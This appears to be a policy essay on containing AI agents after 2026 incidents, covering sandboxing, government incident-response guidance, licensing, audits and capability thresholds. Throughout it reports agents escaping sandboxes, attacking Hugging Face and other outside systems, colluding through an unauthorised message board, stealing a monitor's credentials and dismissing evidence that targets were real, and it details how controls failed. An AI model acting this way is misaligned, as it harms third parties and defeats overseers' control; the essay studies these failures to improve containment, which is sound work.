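Anthropic decided to end live internet access in internal evaluations. The rule depends on the environment, so nobody has to classify the model first, which makes it easy to understand and audit. By itself, it would not have prevented Anthropic's July cases, because the company already believed those environments were offline.

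AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so restricting it would have made a direct difference. It halted its runs on 28 July and made restarting them conditional on better security. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes to its evaluations and the work that remained. These changes concern tests of dangerous capabilities, so the task is the main trigger for them. On 12 October, AISI set out the technical practices it considered most urgent for frontier AI organisations. It published its findings on why Mythos 5 had attempted its attack on an open-source project on 23 October.

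OpenAI's August rules based controls on both the model and the task. This lets a company reserve the most expensive controls for its most dangerous work, but the right controls apply only if two people make correct classifications.

The evidence needed for a restart also differed. OpenAI first let individual workloads resume once they met its security requirements. It set a stricter standard for its largest planned training run, using smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, test the safeguards and gather evidence of alignment. It is much easier to verify that a connection is closed than to verify how a model will behave. But a check of the environment is of little use once the agent finds a route the check didn't cover, and then only evidence about the model helps predict what the agent would do next.

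OpenAI would eventually like developers to justify training with safety cases, the structured, evidence-backed arguments that aviation and nuclear power companies use. It calls this an aspiration for now because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

### Could better sandboxes be enough?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), written after the September escape, the cryptographer Matthew Green weighs the arguments about whether isolation can work at all. He begins with facts that support both sides. OpenAI's agents used several previously unknown flaws, but after the server outage in July, OpenAI rebuilt the server without fixing a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

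That second fact supports the view that the failures were ordinary bad security. Rosenquist (2026) argues in *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI* that AI companies are technically brilliant but lack experience and leadership in cybersecurity, which is a different discipline. Much of the record fits this view. OpenAI gave many agents one password, let a test continue after a correct alert, and had a configuration error in September. Anthropic and Irregular misunderstood each other about whether a connection was open. A competent security team could have prevented or shortened each of these failures with existing methods.

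iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face*, written by a container specialist, argues that containers don't isolate what runs inside them, and that one common way of reducing the danger from kernel flaws may make it worse. Agents are already good at combining several flaws into one attack. Developers can move to virtual machines instead, as OpenAI did, but OpenAI's agents then found ways out of hardened ones.

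The main difficulty for the ordinary-security view is that models like Astra make unknown flaws much easier to find. Good security practice removes known flaws quickly and limits the damage from unknown ones. It has worked tolerably well against human attackers, partly because unknown flaws in hardened systems have been hard to find. A developer that trains a model like Astra also runs thousands of copies of it inside the systems it needs to protect. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, as OpenAI is doing, but they have to find and fix nearly all of them.

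Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, argues that OpenAI is wrong to treat the problem as mostly prosaic. OpenAI's training records support part of this. During one training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack, attempts to probe the infrastructure became more common. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, rose sharply. Patching a server does not change habits that training has strengthened, so the same model would look for another gap.

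The objection goes too far as a description of OpenAI's plan. One of the plan's four areas is alignment, which includes thresholds for intervening during training when a model misbehaves. By November, OpenAI had itself said that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. Mowshowitz's stronger complaint is that the report quotes almost none of the models' reasoning and includes none of the employees' reasoning. Without the employees' reasoning, outsiders cannot judge how much of the failure came from poor security and how much from not taking strange behaviour seriously.

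The two explanations are more compatible than the argument suggests. Ordinary failures explain why agents escaped so easily in 2026, and fixing them will bring most of the immediate gains. But they are a poor guide to how well a careful company could contain a stronger model. A strong agent may need only an afternoon to find undiscovered flaws that a weak agent in the same sandbox would probably never find.

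Disconnecting the environment completely would remove most of the routes that agents have used. Even then, staff must bring in software and data and take out results, and the finished model eventually has to do useful work on connected computers. Isolation can allow time to examine a model in training, but it can't show whether the model will be safe once people give it passwords and network access.

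### What offline tests cannot measure

Tests without internet access are also less realistic, because a skilled human attacker looks up documentation, downloads tools and studies the target's public pages. An agent that can't do these things may score lower than it would in real use, and the developer might then put it in too low a class. AISI had allowed internet access in July so that its agents could download tools.

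Evaluators can replace some of this with local copies of websites and packages. OpenAI describes its approach as "building an offline world" and gives high-risk work access to cached web content only where a task needs it. But nobody can copy the whole internet, so evaluators have to guess what an agent will need.

Cutting off the internet without checking that every task is still possible could lower scores and also produce more of the behaviour that isolation is meant to contain. The problems at OpenAI began with tasks that needed files the agents could not reach. During ExploitGym, agents that were allowed to reason more were also more likely to join the message board. Agents need an accepted way to report that they can't finish a task.

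Simulations also carry the risk that a model that sees only fake internet connections in training may learn to expect all connections to be fake. Mythos 5 attacked real systems partly because it dismissed evidence that they were real. Developers could counter this by training models to behave as though any system might be real, and by scoring them on it. They would also have to stop telling models, as Anthropic's prompts did, that everything in a test is simulated.

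A reasonable compromise is to run most tests offline and a few with a restricted connection, live monitoring and a person ready to disconnect the agent. The connected tests would show how much the offline results understate a model's ability. If agents completed 30% of tasks offline and 45% with the connection, for example, the evaluator would know to leave a wide margin when setting the threshold.

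## Government guidance of late 2026

While AI companies were rewriting their isolation rules, government agencies in three countries published advice on training and testing agents. AISI set out its priorities on 12 October 2026. NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten key practices for handling incidents on 16 October, and Australia followed on 12 November with guidance on test environments. None of these documents creates a legal duty. In *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, Johnson (2026) calls the US document the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on sandboxes for model tests. Johnson adds that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had said their models escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

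The US practices appear in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI, and the agencies define "SI agents" broadly enough to include an ordinary coding agent. They wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate "highly capable" agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes a particular concern with unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. The agencies don't define "highly capable", so a developer has to decide whether its model qualifies. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, might not qualify.

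### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits can be explicit or implicit, and are meant to define the task or ensure human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A control incident can happen during development, evaluation or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company.

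The attack on Hugging Face was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, but some incidents are only one of these. If an agent with access to a company's payment account buys extra computing time that nobody authorised, that is only a control incident, because nobody's computer or data has been attacked. An agent that sends out customer files because it followed instructions an outsider planted in a web page has caused only a cybersecurity incident.

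Because the definition includes the word "implicit", it covers what AISI's agents did. Their prompts did not forbid them to act against real people on the internet, but the limit was obvious. The agencies also list exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error as an example of a control incident, so Anthropic's first judgement that its July cases were closer to operational failures would not have excluded them. The word "significant" is less clear. Anthropic mentioned several sandbox misconfigurations that its models had used without compromising any outside system, and a company could argue either way about whether those cases were significant.

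A near miss is an event that did not lead to a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. For example, in OpenAI's training run of 8 May, an agent tried to reach the internet through the package server and failed. Other agents succeeded within 18 days.

In its press release for the same document, the NSA (2026) described control incidents differently, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. This wording would include an agent that obeys a malicious web page, since it acts outside its user's intent, but the document excludes that case. The wording could also leave out agents that exchange forbidden notes on an internal server, since a company might say that nothing in the outside world had changed. Companies should use the document's definition, which covers warnings like those OpenAI had in May and is much broader than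 the triggers in the state reporting laws.

### Controls to put in place before a test

The ten practices follow the stages of an incident. The table pairs each with a 2026 failure that it might have prevented or limited.

| Stage | Key practice | Related failure |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | OpenAI gave many agents the same password for a shared server |
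| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and staff readiness | On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue after a correct alert |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | AISI had no monitor designed to watch its hacking test |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure monitors | OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the tool that had raised the alarm |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Sandbox restarts erased part of OpenAI's transcripts |
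| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | A kill switch reportedly failed at OpenAI in September |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | OpenAI resumed tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Anthropic could reach only two of the three organisations its agents had attacked |
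| Report | 9. Notify government | California did not consider the Hugging Face hack reportable |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | OpenAI's first account left out the warnings of May and June |

One of the ten recommendations in the first practice is to limit each agent to the information, systems and tools its task requires. OpenAI's agents needed to download packages from the server but had no apparent need to write files there. A read-only account would have prevented the first message board. It might not have prevented the takeover of the server in June, when agents exploited an unknown flaw, so the agencies also advise operators to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" misconfigurations and vulnerabilities.

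That advice partly replaces a capability threshold, because a developer that follows it assumes from the start that its agent is strong and doesn't have to measure the agent's capabilities first. But the agencies do not say how many barriers this assumption requires, so it is hard for a developer to know when it has added enough.

The agencies also recommend single-use infrastructure "where possible". The operator creates a fresh environment for each run and destroys it afterwards, so nothing an agent leaves there can influence the next one. OpenAI would have had to replace shared services as well as sandboxes, because the message board was on a server that kept running after the sandboxes were destroyed. Giving every agent its own package server could be expensive, but dividing agents into small groups would still help. A note on a server shared by 1,000 agents can reach 999 others, but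 it can reach only 19 if each server handles 20 agents and is shut down after the run.

Single-use infrastructure can also destroy evidence, so the operator has to copy the logs out before wiping the environment.

Other recommendations call for a strict allowlist where possible and a monitored gateway for any network access. The agencies connect most of their advice to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, an existing catalogue of security outcomes, which should make the advice easier for ordinary security auditors to check. Of the ten technical recommendations, only the one about giving agents clear instructions, which firewalls and servers don't need, has no reference to earlier guidance.

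None of the ten recommendations contains a number or ranks types of isolation by strictness, so a developer could follow them with either a container or a virtual machine. The agencies expect new technical solutions to keep changing the details, and a precise specification could become outdated quickly. But some precise rules, such as "Never give two agents the same password", would have been as sound in 2023 as in 2026.

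### One alert, from detection to restart

Suppose a developer is running a hacking test with 500 agents in sandboxes that should have no internet access. During the test, a network tool reports that one sandbox has sent data to an outside address.

The developer should already have a control policy that sets out how it intends to respond to defined scenarios and how it will enforce those responses automatically. The agencies let the developer choose the scenarios and responses, so a strict policy would immediately cut the sandbox's connections and page on-call staff, while a milder one might only send an email for the morning shift. The agencies also recommend drills, which would show whether staff respond to pages.

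Next, staff have to decide whether the alert is genuine and whether the monitor has missed anything else. This is easier if they have tested the monitor. If it caught 18 of 20 forbidden connections in a drill, they should assume it might miss about one in ten and check the other 499 agents before calling this an isolated case.

They will probably need AI to do that. Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the guidance cautions against relying solely on AI for this, but the passage Johnson quotes is only about red-teaming, in which people or AI systems attack the controls to find weaknesses. It advises using both people and AI. For monitoring, a workable division is for AI to read everything while people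 check samples and decide what to do about serious alerts.

The developer then has to preserve evidence and stop the agents, and these aims can conflict. Shutting down a sandbox may erase its memory and recent history, while leaving it running to collect evidence may let the agent do more damage. The agencies list evidence before shutdown, but treating that as an instruction to wait would be reckless. They also ask developers to build ways to "block, contain, or terminate" agent activity, which suggests it is better to cut the network first, copy the disk, memory and logs while the agent is isolated, and then end the run.

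The developer should also suspend routine deletion of records for the whole test, including the 499 runs that raised no alert, because the problem may have begun in one of them. The practice is voluntary, so the developer can still choose a retention period too short to cover a late discovery.

Before resuming, the developer should verify and strengthen containment. Repeating the same test is weak verification because, by the rule of three, 500 runs without a breach would only support the claim that the breach rate is below about 1 in 170 under the same conditions. OpenAI closed the route it knew about in July and the agents found another, so the developer also needs people and AI systems to search for routes that the first agent did not use.

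According to Johnson, the guidance calls for executives to be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project, after staff have told them the risks. That would make it harder for on-call staff to let a dangerous test continue on their own authority. How much this helps depends on what the executives are told. In July, the leaders handling OpenAI's security incident did not know about the message board, so their approval of the restart would have added little.

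An outside reviewer could ask what the executives had not been told. The agencies recommend partnering with independent external auditors and evaluators. But critics quoted by Johnson question why AI companies depend so heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when established incident response firms exist. Both kinds of expertise are useful. METR's and Redwood's researchers could explain why OpenAI's agents cooperated, but they did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, as an incident response firm usually would.

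Finally, the developer should contact the owner of the outside address, notify government and share information publicly. Under the agencies' definition, the event can be a control incident even if the outside server suffered no damage. But notification under the practices is voluntary, and the developer has to check separately whether a state law or the EU code requires a report and by when.

### Severity scores and other unfinished work

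The agencies say whether some practices apply may depend on an incident's severity, and they ask organisations to set their own criteria and severity scores for incidents and near misses. They list a common scoring system among their areas for future work. Until one exists, a company can write the scale, score its own incident and use that score to decide which practices apply.

The agencies name two factors, the actions an agent took and their impact on internal or external systems, but how a company combines them can change which incidents it ranks as more serious. Suppose it rates each factor from 1 to 5 and multiplies the ratings. An agent that breaks out of its virtual machine but gets no further than the next barrier might rate 5 for its actions and 1 for impact, for a score of 5. An agent that submits an unauthorised form to another organisation might rate 2 and 3, for a score of 6,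 so the company would treat the form as more serious than the escape.

Using the higher of the two ratings would reverse the order, giving the escape a 5 and the form a 3. This rule is better for deciding whether to stop a test, because a harmless escape may be the last warning before a harmful one. Impact matters more for deciding how urgently to call a victim. A common system might therefore need to report the two ratings separately.

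Red-teaming near critical systems is another area for future work. For now, the agencies advise using AI to attack a company's controls only where actions outside the task could not harm such systems. This advice is sensible but awkward for the developers of the most capable models, who have the most to gain from using them to search for flaws. In October, OpenAI's models found new routes to the internet while testing the company's boundaries. A model that finds such a route could also use it, so the search needs to run in a stronger sandbox than the one being tested.

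### Australia's narrower guidance

The Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence, published *Securing AI testing environments* in 2026. The guidance covers testing models and agents for hacking ability or for use in cyber defence. It focuses mainly on higher-risk testing, where agents can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have reduced the model's safeguards to see the full extent of its abilities.

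The scope therefore depends on the kind of test and what the agent can reach, not on whether a model is judged "highly capable". The guidance would have applied to all the hacking tests that went wrong in 2026, including those with older models. It would not have covered OpenAI's training run of 8 May, in which an agent was working on a spreadsheet, or the escape from a training environment in September. The US practices cover training as well as evaluation, and may also apply to companies that deploy agents. The Australian guidance explicitly excludes environments where agents do live work, for which the directorate has separate advice.

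The first key action in the directorate's guidance is threat modelling, which means working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. Doing this for OpenAI's package server might have led the company to ask what agents could write there and who could read it. The directorate also recommends short-lived credentials that operators can revoke quickly. A password that expired after each run would have made it harder for agents in later runs to keep using the server.

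The directorate tells organisations to test their emergency shutdown procedures. Given the reported failure of OpenAI's kill switch, this looks like one of the most valuable items in either document. The US agencies similarly call for drills and ways to stop agents quickly.

The US agencies recommend instructions that clearly state the task and its limits, while the Australians warn against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Instructions are worth having, but the sandbox has to be strong enough to contain agents that ignore them. OpenAI estimated that its usual runtime and system prompt could cut attacks on infrastructure during its hacking test more than a hundredfold. A hundredfold reduction in the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face would still have left about seven.

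Britain has so far been less prescriptive. AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and that it is not seeking to impose requirements on them. It also observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development, which is a good reason for such standards to cover training, as the US practices do.

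### What victims can expect

The US guidance does address victims, although Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that it leaves them "dangerously exposed". The agencies recommend that operators set up a channel for affected third parties to report incidents and supply information, and the eighth practice is to coordinate with those parties.

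A reporting channel helps only a victim that has noticed the attack and knows whose agent was responsible. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion in July, but OpenAI worked out whose agent was responsible, days after Hugging Face had announced the breach. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. In AISI's test, a software maintainer was dealing with invented identities and would probably not have known whom to contact.

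Operators could send their agents' permitted internet traffic through addresses listed publicly with a contact, so that a victim could look up the source of a suspicious connection. This might have worked for AISI, which had allowed internet access on purpose. It would have been less useful to Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents got around its network controls and took over another company's cloud application.

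Victims who notice nothing depend on the operator to find the incident and tell them which systems the agent reached, what it took and whether it can still get in. An operator worried about a lawsuit has a reason to say less, and under a voluntary practice the victim has no right to demand more. Notifying a government agency could help if the agency passes the warning on. It might be able to contact a victim that the operator cannot reach, as happened with one of Anthropic's three, or recognise that several victims had encountered the same agents.

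Parnes's criticism is therefore stronger as a complaint that victims lack power than as a claim that the practices overlook them. NIST could improve matters when it updates SP 800-61, its general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, which victims can use as well as AI companies. In November, it listed that update as future work in a bulletin on a report about its May workshop, which more than 400 people had attended two months before the Hugging Face attack. The same list includes clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users, but Hugging Face was none of these when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers.

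## Who should set the thresholds

When OpenAI tightened the isolation around Astra in August 2026, its own staff had decided what to measure, where to set the threshold for stricter rules and what to do next. These decisions require different strengths, so several institutions could divide them.

| Candidate | Technical knowledge | Independence | Speed | Power to enforce | Access to evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
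| Single developer | Highest for its own models | None | Days to weeks | Over its own staff | Complete, if it looks |
| Industry agreement | High | Low | Months | Pressure from other members | What members choose to share |
| Standards body | High, largely borrowed from companies | Moderate | Months for a guideline, years for an international standard | None without a law or contract | Published reports and members' contributions |
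| Licensing regulator | Has to hire it | High from companies, lower from politicians | Slow to set up, quick to issue orders | Can fine, suspend or refuse a licence | Can compel it |
| Independent auditors | High but scarce | Depends on who picks and pays them | Weeks to months | None of their own | What a contract or law allows |
| International agreement | Borrowed from member states | High from companies | Years | Weak without national laws | Depends on inspection rights |

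### Developers, alone and together

The argument for letting developers set the thresholds is that they know the most and can act the fastest. OpenAI published its new isolation rules four weeks after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face hack. A regulator relying on public information in those weeks would have worked from OpenAI's first account, which left out the warnings of May and June.

But a developer also bears the cost of its own caution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is accurate, the company's better knowledge did not lead to a better decision. Even Anthropic's chief executive has warned against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, according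 to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026).

An industry agreement makes caution less of a competitive disadvantage, because rivals accept the same limits at the same time. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The companies also agreed to stop their models from accessing technical systems in unintended ways, and to meet regularly to set standards. The accord sets no isolation level and creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

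Self-regulation has worked tolerably well in at least one dangerous industry. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, US operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and rates plants. Its ratings influence what operators pay for insurance, and a federal regulator can close a plant that the industry fails to correct. The accord has no such backing and covers only six companies, none of them Chinese.

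Competition law could be another obstacle, since rivals who agree to limit what they make may break it. An agreement on isolation probably carries less legal risk than one that caps model capabilities, because it restricts how companies run their agents and leaves them free to compete on the product.

### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

A standards body can bring companies, academics and governments together to write requirements that an outsider can check, but only a law, a customer, an insurer or a court can make anyone follow them.

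The EU's AI Act gives legal weight to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to such a standard, regulators must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company can comply some other way, but then it must prove that its way is good enough. California's SB 53 uses standards more loosely, requiring large developers to describe how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. If a developer's framework adopted an isolation standard, the state could fine the developer for ignoring it.

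Governments can also write a standard into their contracts. US defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information must follow NIST's guideline SP 800-171, which is binding on few others. An agency could refuse to buy agents from a developer that does not isolate its training and tests to a stated level. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that NIST's frameworks, though not binding, often influence procurement and what supervisors expect of banks.

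Insurers have an interest in standards because they pay for failures. In the 1890s, US fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment. Similarly, an insurer covering a hacking test could ask for proof that someone had checked the network connection. But insurers need loss data to set a price, and nobody can yet calculate a failure rate for containment. Ordinary policies also would not cover a billion-dollar catastrophe.

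Courts can apply a standard that no legislature has adopted. In 1928, two tugs without working radios missed weather warnings and lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but a US appeals court held these owners liable in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A developer therefore can't rely on the defence that its rivals' sandboxes were just as weak. A published standard also makes a victim's case easier, because it shows that the precaution was known and practical. The US agencies' October practices would make it hard for a developer to argue that nobody had warned against giving agents far more access than their task required.

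Meeting a standard is usually evidence of reasonable care but not a complete defence. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei arguing that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from liability, and that liability alone cannot ensure safety. He is right about at least the second point, because victims cannot sue over an attack they have not noticed.

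### Standards committees and the pace of models

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out plans for industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. The centre asked for comments on agent security by 9 March, and NIST's Information Technology Laboratory asked for comments on agent identity by 2 April. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes the intended products as voluntary guidelines that would inform the industry's own standards.

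Most of this is for organisations that want to use agents. The listening sessions planned for April were about barriers to adoption in finance, health care and education. The identity work could still help with isolation. If every agent had its own credentials, an operator could see which one had written to a shared server and block only that agent. OpenAI could not do this with its shared password. But the initiative's launch documents contain no capability thresholds and no isolation levels for training.

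The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, whose work includes the draft on logging. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, usually needs about three years to take a standard from proposal to publication. In May 2023, the European Commission asked for standards to support the AI Act by April 2025, but SC 42's European counterpart, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, missed that deadline. The delay was one reason EU legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Those standards cover matters such as risk management and record-keeping in finished products, so they would not have applied to OpenAI's test environments even if they had been finished on time.

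At ISO's usual pace, a proposal made when NIST launched its initiative would become a standard in early 2029. A standard published on launch day would have been proposed in February 2023, a month before OpenAI released GPT-4. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of capabilities rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before.

Committees could still define isolation levels, set a common log format and specify how to check that a connection is closed, because none of these depends on the latest model. The capability thresholds could go in a separate schedule that a faster body revises every few months. NIST has shown that it can work at roughly that speed. It held its workshop on incidents in May 2026 and published the key practices with the NSA and CISA in October. Those practices contain no thresholds, though, and numbers would probably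 take longer to agree on than advice.

### What a licence involves

The United States already licenses laboratories to hold dangerous organisms. After letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, Congress required every laboratory that possesses certain pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture. The process has five main parts:

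1. The laboratory applies for specific pathogens, rooms and kinds of work. It names everyone who will have access and appoints an official who is responsible for compliance.
2. The FBI checks those people against criminal and security databases. Inspectors examine the building and the laboratory's plans for safety, security and emergencies.
3. Registration lasts for up to three years. Before the laboratory adds a pathogen or starts a new kind of work, it has to get its registration amended.
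4. Inspectors can return without notice. The laboratory must hold yearly drills, keep its records for three years and report any theft, loss or release immediately.
5. The agencies can suspend or revoke the registration. Holding a listed pathogen without one can be a crime.

A licence for AI could follow the same order. The developer would register before a large training run and name the computing clusters, the kinds of work and the staff who can change network settings. It would need a licence amendment before running hacking tests with reduced safeguards. Inspectors could run their own tests of the connections. A laboratory's duty begins when it possesses a pathogen, whether or not it sells anything, so a similar rule for AI would cover internal use, which most product regulation leaves out.

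Licensing is the only candidate that combines the power to enforce rules with a right to see the evidence, but it does not guarantee good rules. In 2015, a Maryland company found live anthrax in a supposedly dead sample from Dugway Proving Ground, an army laboratory in Utah. Dugway had been sending out live spores by mistake for more than a decade, even though it was registered and inspected. Its method of killing the spores was unreliable, and its checks afterwards failed to detect the survivors. Anthropic's staff made a similar error when they wrongly believed that their test environments were offline. An inspector who only confirms that a procedure exists would miss both errors.

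The pathogen programme has also not been fully independent of the laboratories it oversees. The US Government Accountability Office pointed out in 2017 that the CDC and the Department of Agriculture, which run the programme, had registered laboratories of their own. An AI regulator that also trained models, or depended on a developer for its tools, would have the same problem.

Cost is a common objection. In 2025, when OpenAI was still arguing for fewer state rules, it told California's governor that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. A licence that applied only to the largest training runs would spare most start-ups. Expertise is the more serious problem, because inspectors who can judge a sandbox could earn far more at the companies they inspect. AISI has shown that a government body can recruit such people, though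 it cannot order a developer to stop.

### Auditors and what they may publish

From 2028, Illinois will require yearly audits that test each developer largely against its own framework, so a developer with weak isolation rules could pass by following them. The audits would be much more useful if developers had to include an outside isolation standard in their frameworks.

Auditors can bring scarce expertise to several companies and notice problems that staff have learned to live with, but their weak point is access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers, which is a respectable reason, but readers then have to trust METR's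 reading of evidence that METR itself considered open to several interpretations. It would be better to give a regulator the complete report and the public a redacted one.

Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it promises them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They are to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures that include how well the company oversees its agents. Using several organisations makes it harder for Anthropic to favour the most agreeable one. But Anthropic still chooses the organisations and can end the arrangement, which is voluntary.

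The history of financial auditing is a reason to regulate AI auditors too. US companies had long paid outside accountants to check their books, but Enron still hid its debts before collapsing in 2001. In response, Congress created a public board that inspects financial auditors and can punish them. Illinois will have AI audits before anyone has a comparable way to inspect the auditors.

The federal government has begun to assess models itself. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. Participating developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides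 which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

Separating the two roles would make errors easier to catch. The proposed assessors do not depend on AI companies for money but do depend on the federal government, so they would be more independent of OpenAI than of the Pentagon. Neither the order nor the proposal addresses the more basic problem that an agent may have spent months in training and internal use before the 30-day pre-release period begins. Classifying a threshold also makes it hard for developers to train towards, but people outside government would find it just as hard to criticise.

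### Measuring capability

Whoever sets a threshold needs something to measure, and AI has no unit that works as well as money does in US banking law. Bommasani and colleagues note that the law singles out banks with at least $250 billion in assets for closer scrutiny.

Training compute comes closest. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens it trains on. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁶ operations to train, which is the threshold in the state laws. A developer knows this figure before training starts, and an inspector can check it against the size of the cluster and the length of the run.

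Fixed computing thresholds become less reliable as methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years with an eighth of the operations, well below the threshold. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that frontier AI laws largely assume that greater ability comes from more pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies were already turning to models that reason for longer when they run. SB 53 partly addresses this by counting the computing used in later training, but it does not count what a working agent uses afterwards.

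OpenAI has proposed a different yardstick. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss is

*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ ln *p*(token *t* | the tokens before it)

and perplexity is *e* to the power *L*. A lower figure means better prediction. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), OpenAI's loss on its own unpublished code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. In natural logarithms, this means that the typical probability a model gave to the correct next token rose from about 37% to 47%. Small changes in loss can therefore go with large changes in what a model can do.

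On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a policy based on this idea. Developers would agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and nobody would pass a limit without showing that safeguards are adequate. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that under the proposal the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The proposal does not specify where that limit lies, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

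Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed the disclosure, published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that relying on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. His figures support the first objection. The Rupture Brief reports that GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o1 have the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The difference comes from training after the stage that loss measures.

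This weakness matters even more for isolation, because perplexity would not have reflected the persistence that OpenAI trained into the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. A company that kept its model's loss just under an agreed limit could still produce an agent much harder to contain.

Kaplan also points out that each company measures loss on its own code, so the two curves are not comparable. A neutral body could test every model on the same secret text, but it would have to correct for how each model divides text into tokens. Suppose one model splits a file into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.8 per token, and another splits it into 300 tokens with a loss of 0.7. The second has a lower loss per token but a higher total loss, 210 against 200, so it predicts the file slightly worse. Dividing the total loss by the file's length in bytes corrects for this. Gaming would be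 harder to prevent, because a developer could leave code out of pretraining to make the measured model look weaker, then add it later.

Perplexity may still be a better measure than compute. A member of METR quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, argues this because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently. Better methods lower loss without changing the number of operations.

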